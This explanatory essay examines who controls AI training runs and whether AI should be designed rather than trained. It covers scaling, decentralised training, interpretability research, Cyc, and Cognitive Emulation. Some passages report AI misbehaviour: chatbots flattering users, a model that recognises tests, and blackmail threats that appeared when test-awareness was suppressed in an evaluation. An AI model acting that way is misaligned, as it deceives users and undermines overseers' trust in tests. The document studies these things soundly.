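# Who should control the training of large AI models, and should people design them instead?

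## What are the two disputes about how large AI models are made?

Large AI models are programs that companies and research groups make by training. A computer adjusts billions of numbers until the program does well at a chosen task, and nobody writes out the steps for doing that task. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on these models. One dispute is over whether people should build advanced AI from parts that they specify and can explain, or let its abilities emerge from very large training runs. The other is over whether one authority, a few companies, or many independent participants should direct those runs.

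People in both disputes call for keeping AI "in human hands", but they mean different things by it. Some want engineers to write the system themselves. Others accept training but want people to set the goals, approve the main steps and understand the work well enough to refuse it. Others are concerned with who decides. Aguirre (2025) uses the phrase in this last sense in *Keep the Future Human*. A physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, he objects to leaving the matter in "the hands of a few CEOs in Silicon Valley". He wants governments to cap the computation that goes into AI and developers to build controllable tools, including trained models.

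### Training, one step at a time

Large AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. These models have billions of weights, sometimes more than a trillion. Training produces the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Developers collect the text, clean it and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), puts the usual amount in the trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains each next token the model has to predict.

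Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". The model receives the first five words and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Say it gives "Paris" 0.25. The training program then measures the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the true token received: −ln(0.25), about 1.39. Had the model been certain of "Paris", the loss would have been zero. Next, the program works out for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

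new weight = old weight − (step size) × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

Afterwards the model might give "Paris" 0.26, for a loss of 1.35. The gain is tiny, so the method depends on many repetitions. In practice, each step averages the error over a large batch of text before changing the weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 went through about 235,000 steps, each on some 63 million tokens. All the computers involved need the same updated weights before they can begin the next step, which is why training has traditionally needed very fast links between chips.

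Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training. They show the model examples of good answers and use the same predict-and-adjust step to make it more likely to produce answers like them. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may come from people's ratings, usually through a second model trained to imitate the raters. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can assign the scores, such as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

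The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes post-training as using less computation than pretraining but a lot of human labour. It also finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. So people who consider only pretraining when they argue about "the training run" miss a growing part of what makes a model capable and much of what determines how it behaves.

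### Counting the computation

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. A rule of thumb gives the figure for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The reasoning goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the model makes a prediction, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about two operations per weight. Working backwards through the network to find how each weight should move costs about twice as much, another four. That makes six operations for every weight and every token.

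In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using computers spread over several continents. The rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is the figure Epoch AI uses. In early 2025, Aguirre put the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect this because their models were wide and their texts short. For models that use only part of their weights on any one token, N should count only that part. The rule also doesn't cover reinforcement learning well, because generating the answers that the training program will score takes additional computation.

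Models with a similar C can also differ greatly in size, because a developer can trade parameters against tokens. In the figures that van Duijn and colleagues collect for two models from the Google company DeepMind, Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule, these come to about 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly the same computation for models that differ fourfold in size. The Chinchilla researchers concluded that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. Developers who expect many users often use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

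Developers pay for runs of this size because the results are fairly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues found that, across models of very different sizes, the loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation grow, so a laboratory can estimate what a bigger run will achieve before paying for it. But the returns diminish. Doubling the number of parameters, with ample data, cut the loss by only about 5%. Steady progress by this route therefore requires multiplying the budget, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* now puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, so the dispute over how models should be made also involves who has the power to make them.

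### Three meanings of "distributed"

People on both sides of the control dispute speak of "distributed" training, and the word has at least three meanings.

In the oldest, purely technical sense, distributed training means that many chips share the work, typically inside one building. No single chip could train a large model in a reasonable time. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that every frontier run (a run that produces one of the most capable models of its time) is now distributed in this sense. Calling training "distributed" therefore doesn't tell us who controls it, since one company may own every chip, the building and the power contract.

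Kryś and colleagues propose reserving the term "distributed training" for runs that span several distant sites under one coordinating organisation. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5. The companies do this mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and it is hard to get permits and power for several gigawatts in one place. The same organisation still controls a run when it is spread over ten sites.

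In decentralised training, by contrast, the computers belong to many independent owners and usually communicate over the internet, as with INTELLECT-1. Authors use the term differently. Epoch AI has used "decentralized" for the linked data centres of a single giant company as well as for pooled home computers. Kryś and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a decentralised run has no central coordinator. By their account, no training system had fully met that standard by mid-2025. Most networks still relied on one server to combine the updates, or on one organisation to tell each machine what to do. It is easier to check who owns the machines than whether a run has a central coordinator, but ownership doesn't show who is in charge.

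### Five powers over a training run

"Control" is too broad a term because it covers several powers that different people can hold. Someone has to start the training run, choose its data and aims, hold the weights, be able to stop the run, and decide who may use the finished model.

Starting a training run takes money, chips and staff. Some developers pretrain on their own computers, while others rent them from a cloud provider, which can then block a run even if it has no other part in it. In a decentralised network, contributors can withhold their machines, but somebody still has to propose a model and write the software the machines will run.

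The choice of data and aims is less visible and may matter more to the model's users. Developers decide which sources to favour, what to filter out, and which answers to score highly in post-training. Some also write principles for the model to follow. Small decisions can have large effects. For example, van Duijn and colleagues note that automatic filters against toxic text can also remove ordinary writing in African American English. People who lend a graphics card to a training run have no say in these choices unless the project's rules give them one.

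Whoever holds a model's weights after training can run the model, copy it or train it further for a new purpose. One developer normally holds all the weights, but a network can divide the model so that no participant's machine needs to store all of it. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training over the internet that splits the model like this, and presents the split as a way to keep a trained model's value with the network that made it.

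Whoever runs a data centre can stop training there by cutting the power, but a fully peer-to-peer network would have no equivalent switch. Kryś and colleagues describe designs in which the remaining machines reorganise themselves when one drops out and continue training. This protects the run from accidents, but also from a regulator trying to stop it. Stopping the training also wouldn't recall any copies of the weights already in circulation.

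A developer can control how a model is used by keeping the weights private and selling access through a website or a programming interface, which allows it to refuse customers and watch for misuse. Or it can release an open-weight model, which anyone may download, as Meta did with Llama 3. Meta alone started that training run, chose the data and could have stopped it at any time, but it then gave up exclusive possession of the weights and most of its practical say over their use. Calling Llama 3 "centralised" or "open" therefore invites a pointless argument unless one specifies whether the word refers to control over training or over use.

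### Two questions, four combinations

Whether people designed or trained a system is independent of whether control over it is central or dispersed, and all four combinations have existed. Here, a designed system is one whose working parts people specified and can explain.

| | Central control | Dispersed control |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | Cyc, a company's hand-built knowledge base | Stockfish before 2020, an open-source chess program by volunteers |
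| **Trained** | Grok 3, xAI's frontier model of early 2025 | A 7.5-billion-parameter model that a volunteer network trained with the start-up Pluralis Research |

The company Cycorp employed people to write Cyc, a store of common-sense facts and rules. Contributors to the chess program Stockfish wrote by hand the rules it used to evaluate positions, and its licence let anyone copy the code and continue developing it elsewhere. In 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions. This began to move Stockfish from the top row of the table to the bottom, but the project remained as open as before. Publishing Llama 3's weights moved it across the table instead, because this dispersed some of the control over the model without changing how Meta had made it.

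*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a larger model than the volunteer-trained one, with 72 billion parameters. Anyone could help pretrain it over an ordinary internet connection, although contributors may not be volunteers, since there was an incentive scheme for them.

The two questions are independent, but their answers can be correlated. A hand-written program splits easily into pieces that strangers can work on in their spare time, whereas a large training run needs a great deal of hardware at once, which favours organisations that can house it in one place. This pressure comes from cost and engineering, and it could weaken as methods change. For now, someone who argues for training at the largest scale is usually also arguing for an arrangement in which few organisations can take part. Someone who objects to that concentration could support building AI by another method or sharing out the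 powers over training, but evidence for one remedy is not evidence for the other.

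## Is a trained model made by people, or does it emerge from the training run?

Developers write the training program and choose what goes into it, but they don't write the weights. Whether people made the resulting model depends partly on what "made" means. It matters more whether developers can know what a system produced this way will aim at.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, warned that researchers who relied on empirical methods such as neural networks might build some kind of AI without understanding how it worked. Walid Saba recalls this warning in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, on the Communications of the ACM blog. Some of the people who now build these systems agree with McCarthy. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, likes to repeat his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more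 than they are built".

### "Grown, not crafted"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of AI development, turned this observation into an argument against building AI that surpasses people. It appears in a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called "Grown, Not Crafted", and on web pages that accompany the book, including *Why does gradient descent matter?* Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

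1. People write the training program, and they understand that program.
2. The program adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until the model does well at its training tasks.
3. Nobody chose what any particular weight does, and nobody can yet work out most of it by inspecting the finished model.
4. Models with quite different aims could do equally well in training.
5. Therefore nobody can vouch for the aims of the model that comes out.

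In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. They say Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in the program and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. An engineer who knows how to train a language model knows a great deal about the training but very little about the numbers it produces.

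The conclusion depends on the claim that models with different aims could do equally well in training. If good performance guaranteed good aims, developers wouldn't need to look inside. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* by pointing to squirrels, which hoard nuts by instinct, without any plan to survive the winter and reproduce. Natural selection favoured hoarding because it worked, and an instinct was much easier to arrive at than a long-term plan. They think that training gives models similar shallow drives. A model that people reward for being helpful might come to aim at helping them, or at getting them to say that it helped, and the training data often fits both. They think this is why some chatbots flatter users even when flattery does harm.

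The flattery example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view, although it also shows how much people's choices matter, since developers had rewarded the flattering answers. Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they compare developers to natural selection. Unlike natural selection, developers can write new examples to discourage a bad habit and train the model again, but only if they notice the habit.

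### Search and design

Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) explains more generally why how an artifact is made affects whether people can trust it. In design, people learn how their materials behave and build things from them. In search, which includes training a neural network, they write down a measure of success and have a computer try many candidates, keeping whatever scores best.

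A designer produces an artifact and a simple, accurate account of it. Flint calls the account a "helpful story" and the two together an abstraction layer. Someone building a shed needs to know that timber can bear weight and that a saw will cut it at any angle, but not how the sawmill made it. A programmer can use a database by thinking of rows and tables, without knowing where its bits are stored in memory.

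Designers get such stories by alternating between construction, in which they put pieces together until something works, and factorization, in which they rearrange what they have built into parts with short descriptions, so that they can build on those parts without remembering the details. Flint describes search, which includes training, as construction without factorization. The training program scores the model and changes it, and an incomprehensible model can score as well as a comprehensible one. Most possible models are incomprehensible, so training will usually produce one unless somebody makes comprehensibility part of the goal.

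Flint illustrates the difference with a program that has to sort lists of whole numbers, in a setting where one mistake would kill many people. Even if a trained network passes every test, the tests contain a longest list and a largest number, and they can't show what the network will do beyond those limits. A programmer who writes a sorting algorithm can follow its steps and show that they work for any list. To trust the network as much, Flint would want to take it apart and write down what each piece does, which would provide the explanation that training didn't. He admits that the example favours design, because people already know how to sort. When he wrote, nobody knew how to design a program that could tell cats from dogs, but search solved that problem easily.

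The distinction between design and search is less clear in practice. Programmers also search when they try things, watch them fail and try again. Evolution is a search, and it produced hearts, lungs and bones, which anatomists can describe separately. So a search can produce separately describable parts that nobody specified, and researchers can check whether trained models have such parts.

### What developers do decide

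People also design a good deal of the search itself. Their decisions include:

- The architecture, which is the number and type of layers and the way information passes between them. Training then settles what each layer does.
- The data, although developers can't list everything the model will learn from it.
- The objective. A model that is trained to predict text may acquire many other abilities because they help it to predict.
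- Post-training. Developers can read the answers they reward, but the same answer can come from different internal processes.
- Release. Developers can test a finished model, train it further or decide not to offer it to anyone.

In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott compares training a language model to gardening. A gardener picks the soil, seeds, water and light, but doesn't directly control how the plant grows. Trott finds the metaphor useful because it conveys both that people create language models and that they lack the control and understanding we expect engineers to have.

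Trott has reservations about the metaphor because it doesn't explain what people fail to understand, or why. He describes two gaps. First, models learn to do things nobody explicitly trained them to do, and researchers have no good theory of which abilities to expect. He imagines training a machine of cogs and levers to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding that it has also learned to drive. Second, researchers can know every weight and every arithmetic step without knowing which parts produce which behaviour. Trott now prefers to say directly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how, but often don't know why it ends up doing other things as well.

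The metaphor can also mislead by making a model seem harder to examine than it is. A biologist can't read out the position of every atom in a plant, but someone who has a model's weights can read every number in them, change one, and run the same input again to see the effect.

### Would a hand-written system be easier to understand?

Critics of the "grown" argument reply that a hand-written system with enough knowledge to match a language model might also be too large and tangled for anyone to understand, so the difficulty may not come from training.

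John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a version of this reply. He starts from a textbook diagram of causes, in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Wentworth points out that the diagram seems clear mainly because of its labels, which the mathematics doesn't use. The same arrows and calculations could describe how the season affects a bedroom's temperature and a person's exercise, which both affect that person's sleep and therefore their productivity. If someone replaces the labels with random strings, the program runs exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about. For Wentworth, interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. Labelling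 a part "tree" doesn't establish that it tracks trees, any more than a hunch about an unlabelled neuron establishes what that neuron tracks.

The researcher Steven Byrnes, reviewing Wentworth's post, agreed with the point but thought the title too strong. If one method solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the smaller system is plainly easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the smaller system may still be simpler, but nobody will understand either. Byrnes would have claimed only that systems built on logic or probability can also be giant inscrutable messes.

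In a related post, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that language models are hard to interpret because people write about an enormous range of real and imaginary things, which a model has to represent to predict their writing well. He therefore expects any learned system that predicts text as well as today's models to be hard to interpret at first, whatever its internal form. He thinks talk of easier alternatives distracts people with options that probably don't exist.

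These arguments work well against the idea that logic is legible merely because it is logic, but less well against hand-written systems, because Wentworth and 1a3orn mostly discuss systems that learn their contents. Unlike a trained network, a hand-written rule about trees at least has a label that records what the programmer meant, and colleagues can check the rule against that intention. Flint also observes that engineers have built search engines with billions of lines of code in a few years, whereas biologists have studied trees for centuries and haven't finished. Good factorization can thus keep a very large artifact workable, even when no single person understands all of it.

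It isn't clear that a program could stay factorized if it covered everything a language model covers. Rules about the world have exceptions, and the exceptions interact, so a million readable rules could produce behaviour that none of their writers expected. Nobody has hand-written a system with the range of a current language model, so there is no direct comparison. The reply does establish that whether people wrote a system doesn't determine whether they can understand it. Some hand-written programs are understood by nobody, while researchers can fully work out trained models that are small enough.

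### What researchers can read from a trained model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained models. Most researchers look at activations, the temporary numbers a model computes while handling a particular input, and try to connect them to concepts or behaviour. Others study how a model's internal structure arose. Naomi Saphra, profiled in Quanta Magazine (2025), draws on evolutionary biology and argues that researchers can only understand a model by studying the training that produced it.

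In late 2024, researchers at the laboratory Transluce used activations to diagnose a well-known error in language models, which at the time often claimed that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. They had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each part of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the small model about 9.11, some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the team suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the work with admiration, but Yudkowsky also noted that anyone could have fixed the same fault in a five-line program without months of research.

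In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each token, such a model keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, which every layer reads and updates. The final layer's vector determines the next word, but the vectors in the middle layers have no obvious meaning. The team's method, the Jacobian lens, turns a middle-layer vector into a ranked list of words.

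It first measures how a small change in the vector at a given layer would change the final vectors at that token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. The team averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand texts, because in any single text the result would mix what the model is generally disposed to say with what it happens to be doing there. This gives one matrix J for each layer. For a middle vector h, the word scores are then

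scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the model's own table for turning a final vector into word scores, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. A high score means that h tends, on average, to make the model say that word now or later. The team call the patterns that the lens picks out the "J-space".

The readout might only reflect decisions made elsewhere in the model, so the researchers also altered the patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the model's processing, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers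 about the country's capital, language, continent and currency together, which suggests that several processes use the same representation.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether these patterns matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They split the vectors for various concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. In one test, the model thought of an item from a category and then named it, while the researchers tried to substitute another item. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five candidate answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder with equal strength. This is good evidence that what the model reports passes through these patterns.

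Most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Anthropic reports that when researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and recognised sentiment, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

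The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know what decides which concepts enter the J-space. Anthropic was also studying its own models, which makes outside checks important. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the *External commentary* that Anthropic invited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

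This work gives some support to both sides. The J-space clearly emerged in training, since nobody at Anthropic designed it. But it is orderly enough that researchers can read part of it and predict what will happen when they change it. Training can therefore produce something like the shared, reusable parts that Flint associates with design. It doesn't produce an explanation of those parts, so researchers have to reconstruct one afterwards, and so far they have only fragments.

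### How much of the argument survives

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people write the training program and that nobody chooses what the individual weights do. Their claim that nobody understands the result now needs qualifying, since researchers can identify some internal patterns and change a model's behaviour by editing them. Before the work on the J-space, they guessed, without offering a calculation, that interpretability was between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. The newer results justify more optimism, but researchers still understand these models far less well than engineers understood Deep Blue.

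Developers also have more influence over a model's internal workings than the word "grown" suggests. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. So people can push a model's aims in a chosen direction, although it is much harder for them to confirm what those aims have become.

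People already rely on many things they don't fully understand. A contributor to the discussion of *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* compares trained models to plant varieties and most medicines, whose behaviour is also hard to explain. Doctors prescribe such medicines because trials show that they work, but a model, unlike a medicine, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario that tempted it to blackmail an executive, and it never did so. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When the researchers suppressed the activation patterns linked to being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Editing a model's activations puts it in an artificial state, so this result doesn't prove what the model would do in a real case, but it makes good behaviour in tests weaker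 evidence of good aims.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. For now, developers cannot use testing or inspection to vouch for how a capable model will behave in situations unlike those they have examined. This is a serious reason for caution about giving such models power. It is a reason to write AI by hand only if a hand-written system could be capable enough to replace them and people could still understand it at the size this would require.

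## Could a capable AI system be designed by hand?

AI researchers spent decades writing systems by hand before trained networks overtook those systems. The best known are expert systems, which apply rules obtained from specialists. An expert system holds a list of facts and a list of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A part called the inference engine finds rules whose conditions match the facts, adds their conclusions to the list of facts and repeats the search, so one conclusion can trigger another rule.

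Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, reasoned in this way when its owners tried it on insider trading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reports that it spotted a possible case after learning from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other. With invented names, and a last rule added for illustration, the chain runs:

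- Fact: Ann and Bob sat next to each other several years ago.
- Rule: if two people sat next to each other, they know each other. So Ann knows Bob.
- Rule: if someone buys a company's shares just before good news, and knows a person who had the news early, flag the purchase. Ann bought such shares and Bob had the news, so the program flags her purchase.

An investigator who doubts the warning can follow the chain backwards. If Bob was on leave the whole time, the seating rule is wrong, and an engineer knows which line to change. But somebody has to think of the rule and its exceptions. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat (1995), noted that even the everyday assertions he used as examples were true only by default, meaning that they could have exceptions.

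### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 because his earlier programs eventually stopped producing new ideas. One started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered some well-known mathematics, and then produced nothing else of interest. Its successor, Eurisko, still needed human judgment to guide it. According to *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary reposted by PlanetKR, he concluded that machines first needed common sense, such as the knowledge that you can't be in two places at once, or that you hold a coffee cup with the open end up.

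Douglas Lenat planned to have people enter common sense knowledge into his program, Cyc, by hand until it knew enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. In 1995 he still had "very high" hopes that Cyc would understand language and learn within ten years.

Lenat estimated the labour for Cyc roughly correctly but greatly underestimated the number of rules. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes figures that Yuxi Liu assembled from archives: 2,000 person-years, $200 million and about 30 million assertions, more than a hundred times the original estimate. The reposted obituary gives more than 25 million rules, so the total depends on the date and on what is counted. On Liu's figures, each person-year produced about 15,000 assertions, or 60 per working day, at nearly $7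 each. Cyc never reached the stage at which it was supposed to learn for itself.

Cyc's writers could use general rules to avoid entering trivial facts one by one. For example, it would take tens of millions of entries to state separately that no mouse is a moose, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing. Cyc could cover all of these with the family tree of the kinds and one general rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to contain the other. Even so, the writers had to keep adding entries to cover common sense.

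Whether Cyc failed depends on what people wanted from it. Liu considers it a failure as a route to general intelligence. He found no results on public benchmarks, and the commercial uses he could trace closely resembled the expert systems and data-integration services that other companies sold. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* with techniques for organising knowledge that have affected most people's lives. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it and thought it showed the limits of logic alone. Near the end of his life, Lenat argued for combining a system like Cyc with a language model.

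Cyc was one project at a company that published little about its workings, so we can't conclude from it that every such attempt would fail. It also wasn't expensive by current standards, since companies now spend similar sums on a single leading model. But Cyc's money mostly paid for people's working hours, which don't get cheaper, while the price of computation fell throughout those forty years.

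### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) based a general claim about AI on that difference. Researchers tend to plan as if the available computing power will stay the same, in which case adding their own knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off. Computation gets cheaper, and a more general method that can use much more of it takes the lead. Sutton names two kinds of method that can keep using more computation: search, in which a program tries many possibilities, and learning.

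Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" draws on four fields. In chess, researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with what they had learned about judging positions from playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In vision, researchers had written programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. The neural networks that replaced them have only a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image.

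The chess example in Sutton's essay doesn't fit well with the essay's frequent use as an argument against designed systems. Sutton acknowledges that learning played little part in Deep Blue, the program that won in 1997. People designed it, its engineers could explain every number in it, and the approach that lost was imitating human chess players. Stockfish is a similar case. Before 2020, its contributors raised its rating by more than 700 Elo points without making the code much longer. A player with a 700-point lead should score about 98% against the weaker one.

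The other examples are harder for designers to answer. A chess programmer can write a rule that a queen is worth more than a pawn and let the machine search from there. Nobody could write an equally good rule for judging a Go position or recognising a spoken word in a noisy room, though people do both. Much of what a language model does looks more like these tasks than like chess. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems Sutton's lesson applies to, and the four cases don't settle that.

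Sutton also compares methods only by how well they perform and doesn't discuss whether people can check them. A rule-based system might miss more insider trading than a trained one but still give investigators a reason they can dispute, which they need. So we can't conclude from the bitter lesson which method is safer. But the safer method will be harder to adopt if it is much weaker, because its users give up abilities that a competitor might keep.

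### Cognitive Emulation

More recent proposals try to keep that loss small by allowing some learning but confining it. Conjecture, a London start-up founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, proposed one called Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm, in February 2023. The company aimed to build systems that would, for example, be good at chess for the same reasons people are. These systems would emulate human reasoning rather than brain cells. Each step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it did what people thought it did and nothing else.

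Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic". Its engineers would use as little Magic as possible and record where they used it. They compared this to Rust, a programming language in which programmers have to mark any section that escapes the usual safety checks with the word "unsafe", so that others know where to look for problems.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes a design in which developers break a job into the steps a competent person would take. They train small models for specific, predictable steps, use large language models sparingly and write the connections between steps in a form that users can read and edit. Suppose a company wants to choose a supplier. One component might extract prices from the offers, an ordinary formula might compare them, another component might summarise the contract terms, and a manager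 would see each result before approving the choice. If the summary were wrong, the manager could trace the error to that step, which would not be possible with a single model that returned only a supplier's name.

Conjecture wanted to make the system safer by limiting it as a whole to roughly human abilities, where existing laws, institutions and habits of supervision already work to some extent. It hoped that such systems could then help with the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. It accepted that people could misuse them, and that this route to advanced AI would be slower than training ever larger models.

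Readers raised several objections when the proposal appeared. One reader pointed out that splitting a system into parts isn't enough to make it understandable, because general abilities might arise from how the parts interact. Conjecture would have to show, for a particular design, that people could understand the whole system. This seems to me to be the central difficulty.

 A workflow for choosing suppliers has few interactions to follow, but Leahy spoke of using CoEm to do science or run companies.

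A chess player raised another objection. He said that he calculates a few moves ahead, but that most of his skill is an intuition for good moves, which he trained on puzzles and can't put into words. If human reasoning contains that much Magic, a system that is good at chess for human reasons will contain it too. Conjecture could reply that people at least know from long experience how human intuition tends to go wrong, but that reply depends on how faithfully the system emulates human reasoning.

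Critics also doubted that the system's limits would hold. One person working at normal speed isn't very dangerous, but a thousand copies working a thousand times faster could be. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leahy acknowledged that someone could probably make a CoEm superhuman by changing some settings, and that its safety case would then fail. The design would still need careful users and protection against theft. Others thought Conjecture would run out of time, since companies training large models could build dangerous systems first.

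Outsiders have had little evidence for judging these objections. Conjecture withheld most technical details, saying that other developers were racing to build powerful AI. By July 2023 it was presenting CoEm as a way to automate business workflows and inviting companies to request a demonstration. Its introduction to CoEm from that time, which was still on its website in September 2025, contains no test results and no comparison with an ordinary language model.

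### Constructability

Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed a more specific procedure in 2024. Under constructability, as they call it, AI writes the code that people used to write for expert systems. The program grows through a loop:

1. A language model receives the current program and a problem to solve, such as a mistake the program has made. It proposes a change in readable code, which programmers call a pull request.
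2. Automatic tests run the changed program, in simulation where a real trial would be risky. Other models look for faults and explain what the code does.
3. People review the change and accept it, reject it or ask for another version.
4. An accepted change becomes part of the program, and the next round starts from there.

Each correction, unlike an adjustment to a network's weights, is a piece of text with a stated purpose, and people can remove it later. The powerful model that writes the code stays confined to the laboratory, and only the audited program leaves it. Gédéon and Segerie would start with hybrids, which use small networks for narrow tasks, and they prefer many specialised programs to one general agent.

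Gédéon and Segerie's case for feasibility includes two systems that use language models to write code. Eureka writes reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training, and its formulas have outperformed those written by human experts. Voyager plays the game Minecraft by writing short functions for new skills. Gédéon and Segerie would review all such functions before release and delete any written for fighting people. The two examples only partly support their case, because Eureka's readable formula is still used to train a neural network and Voyager depends on a language model while it plays.

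They also estimate how large a readable general system might be. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for twenty years would know about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as they attribute to Apple's macOS. The estimate shows that the number needn't be astronomical, but such estimates can be far too low. Cyc ended up with more than a hundred times as many rules as Lenat had estimated it would need, and even those weren't enough.

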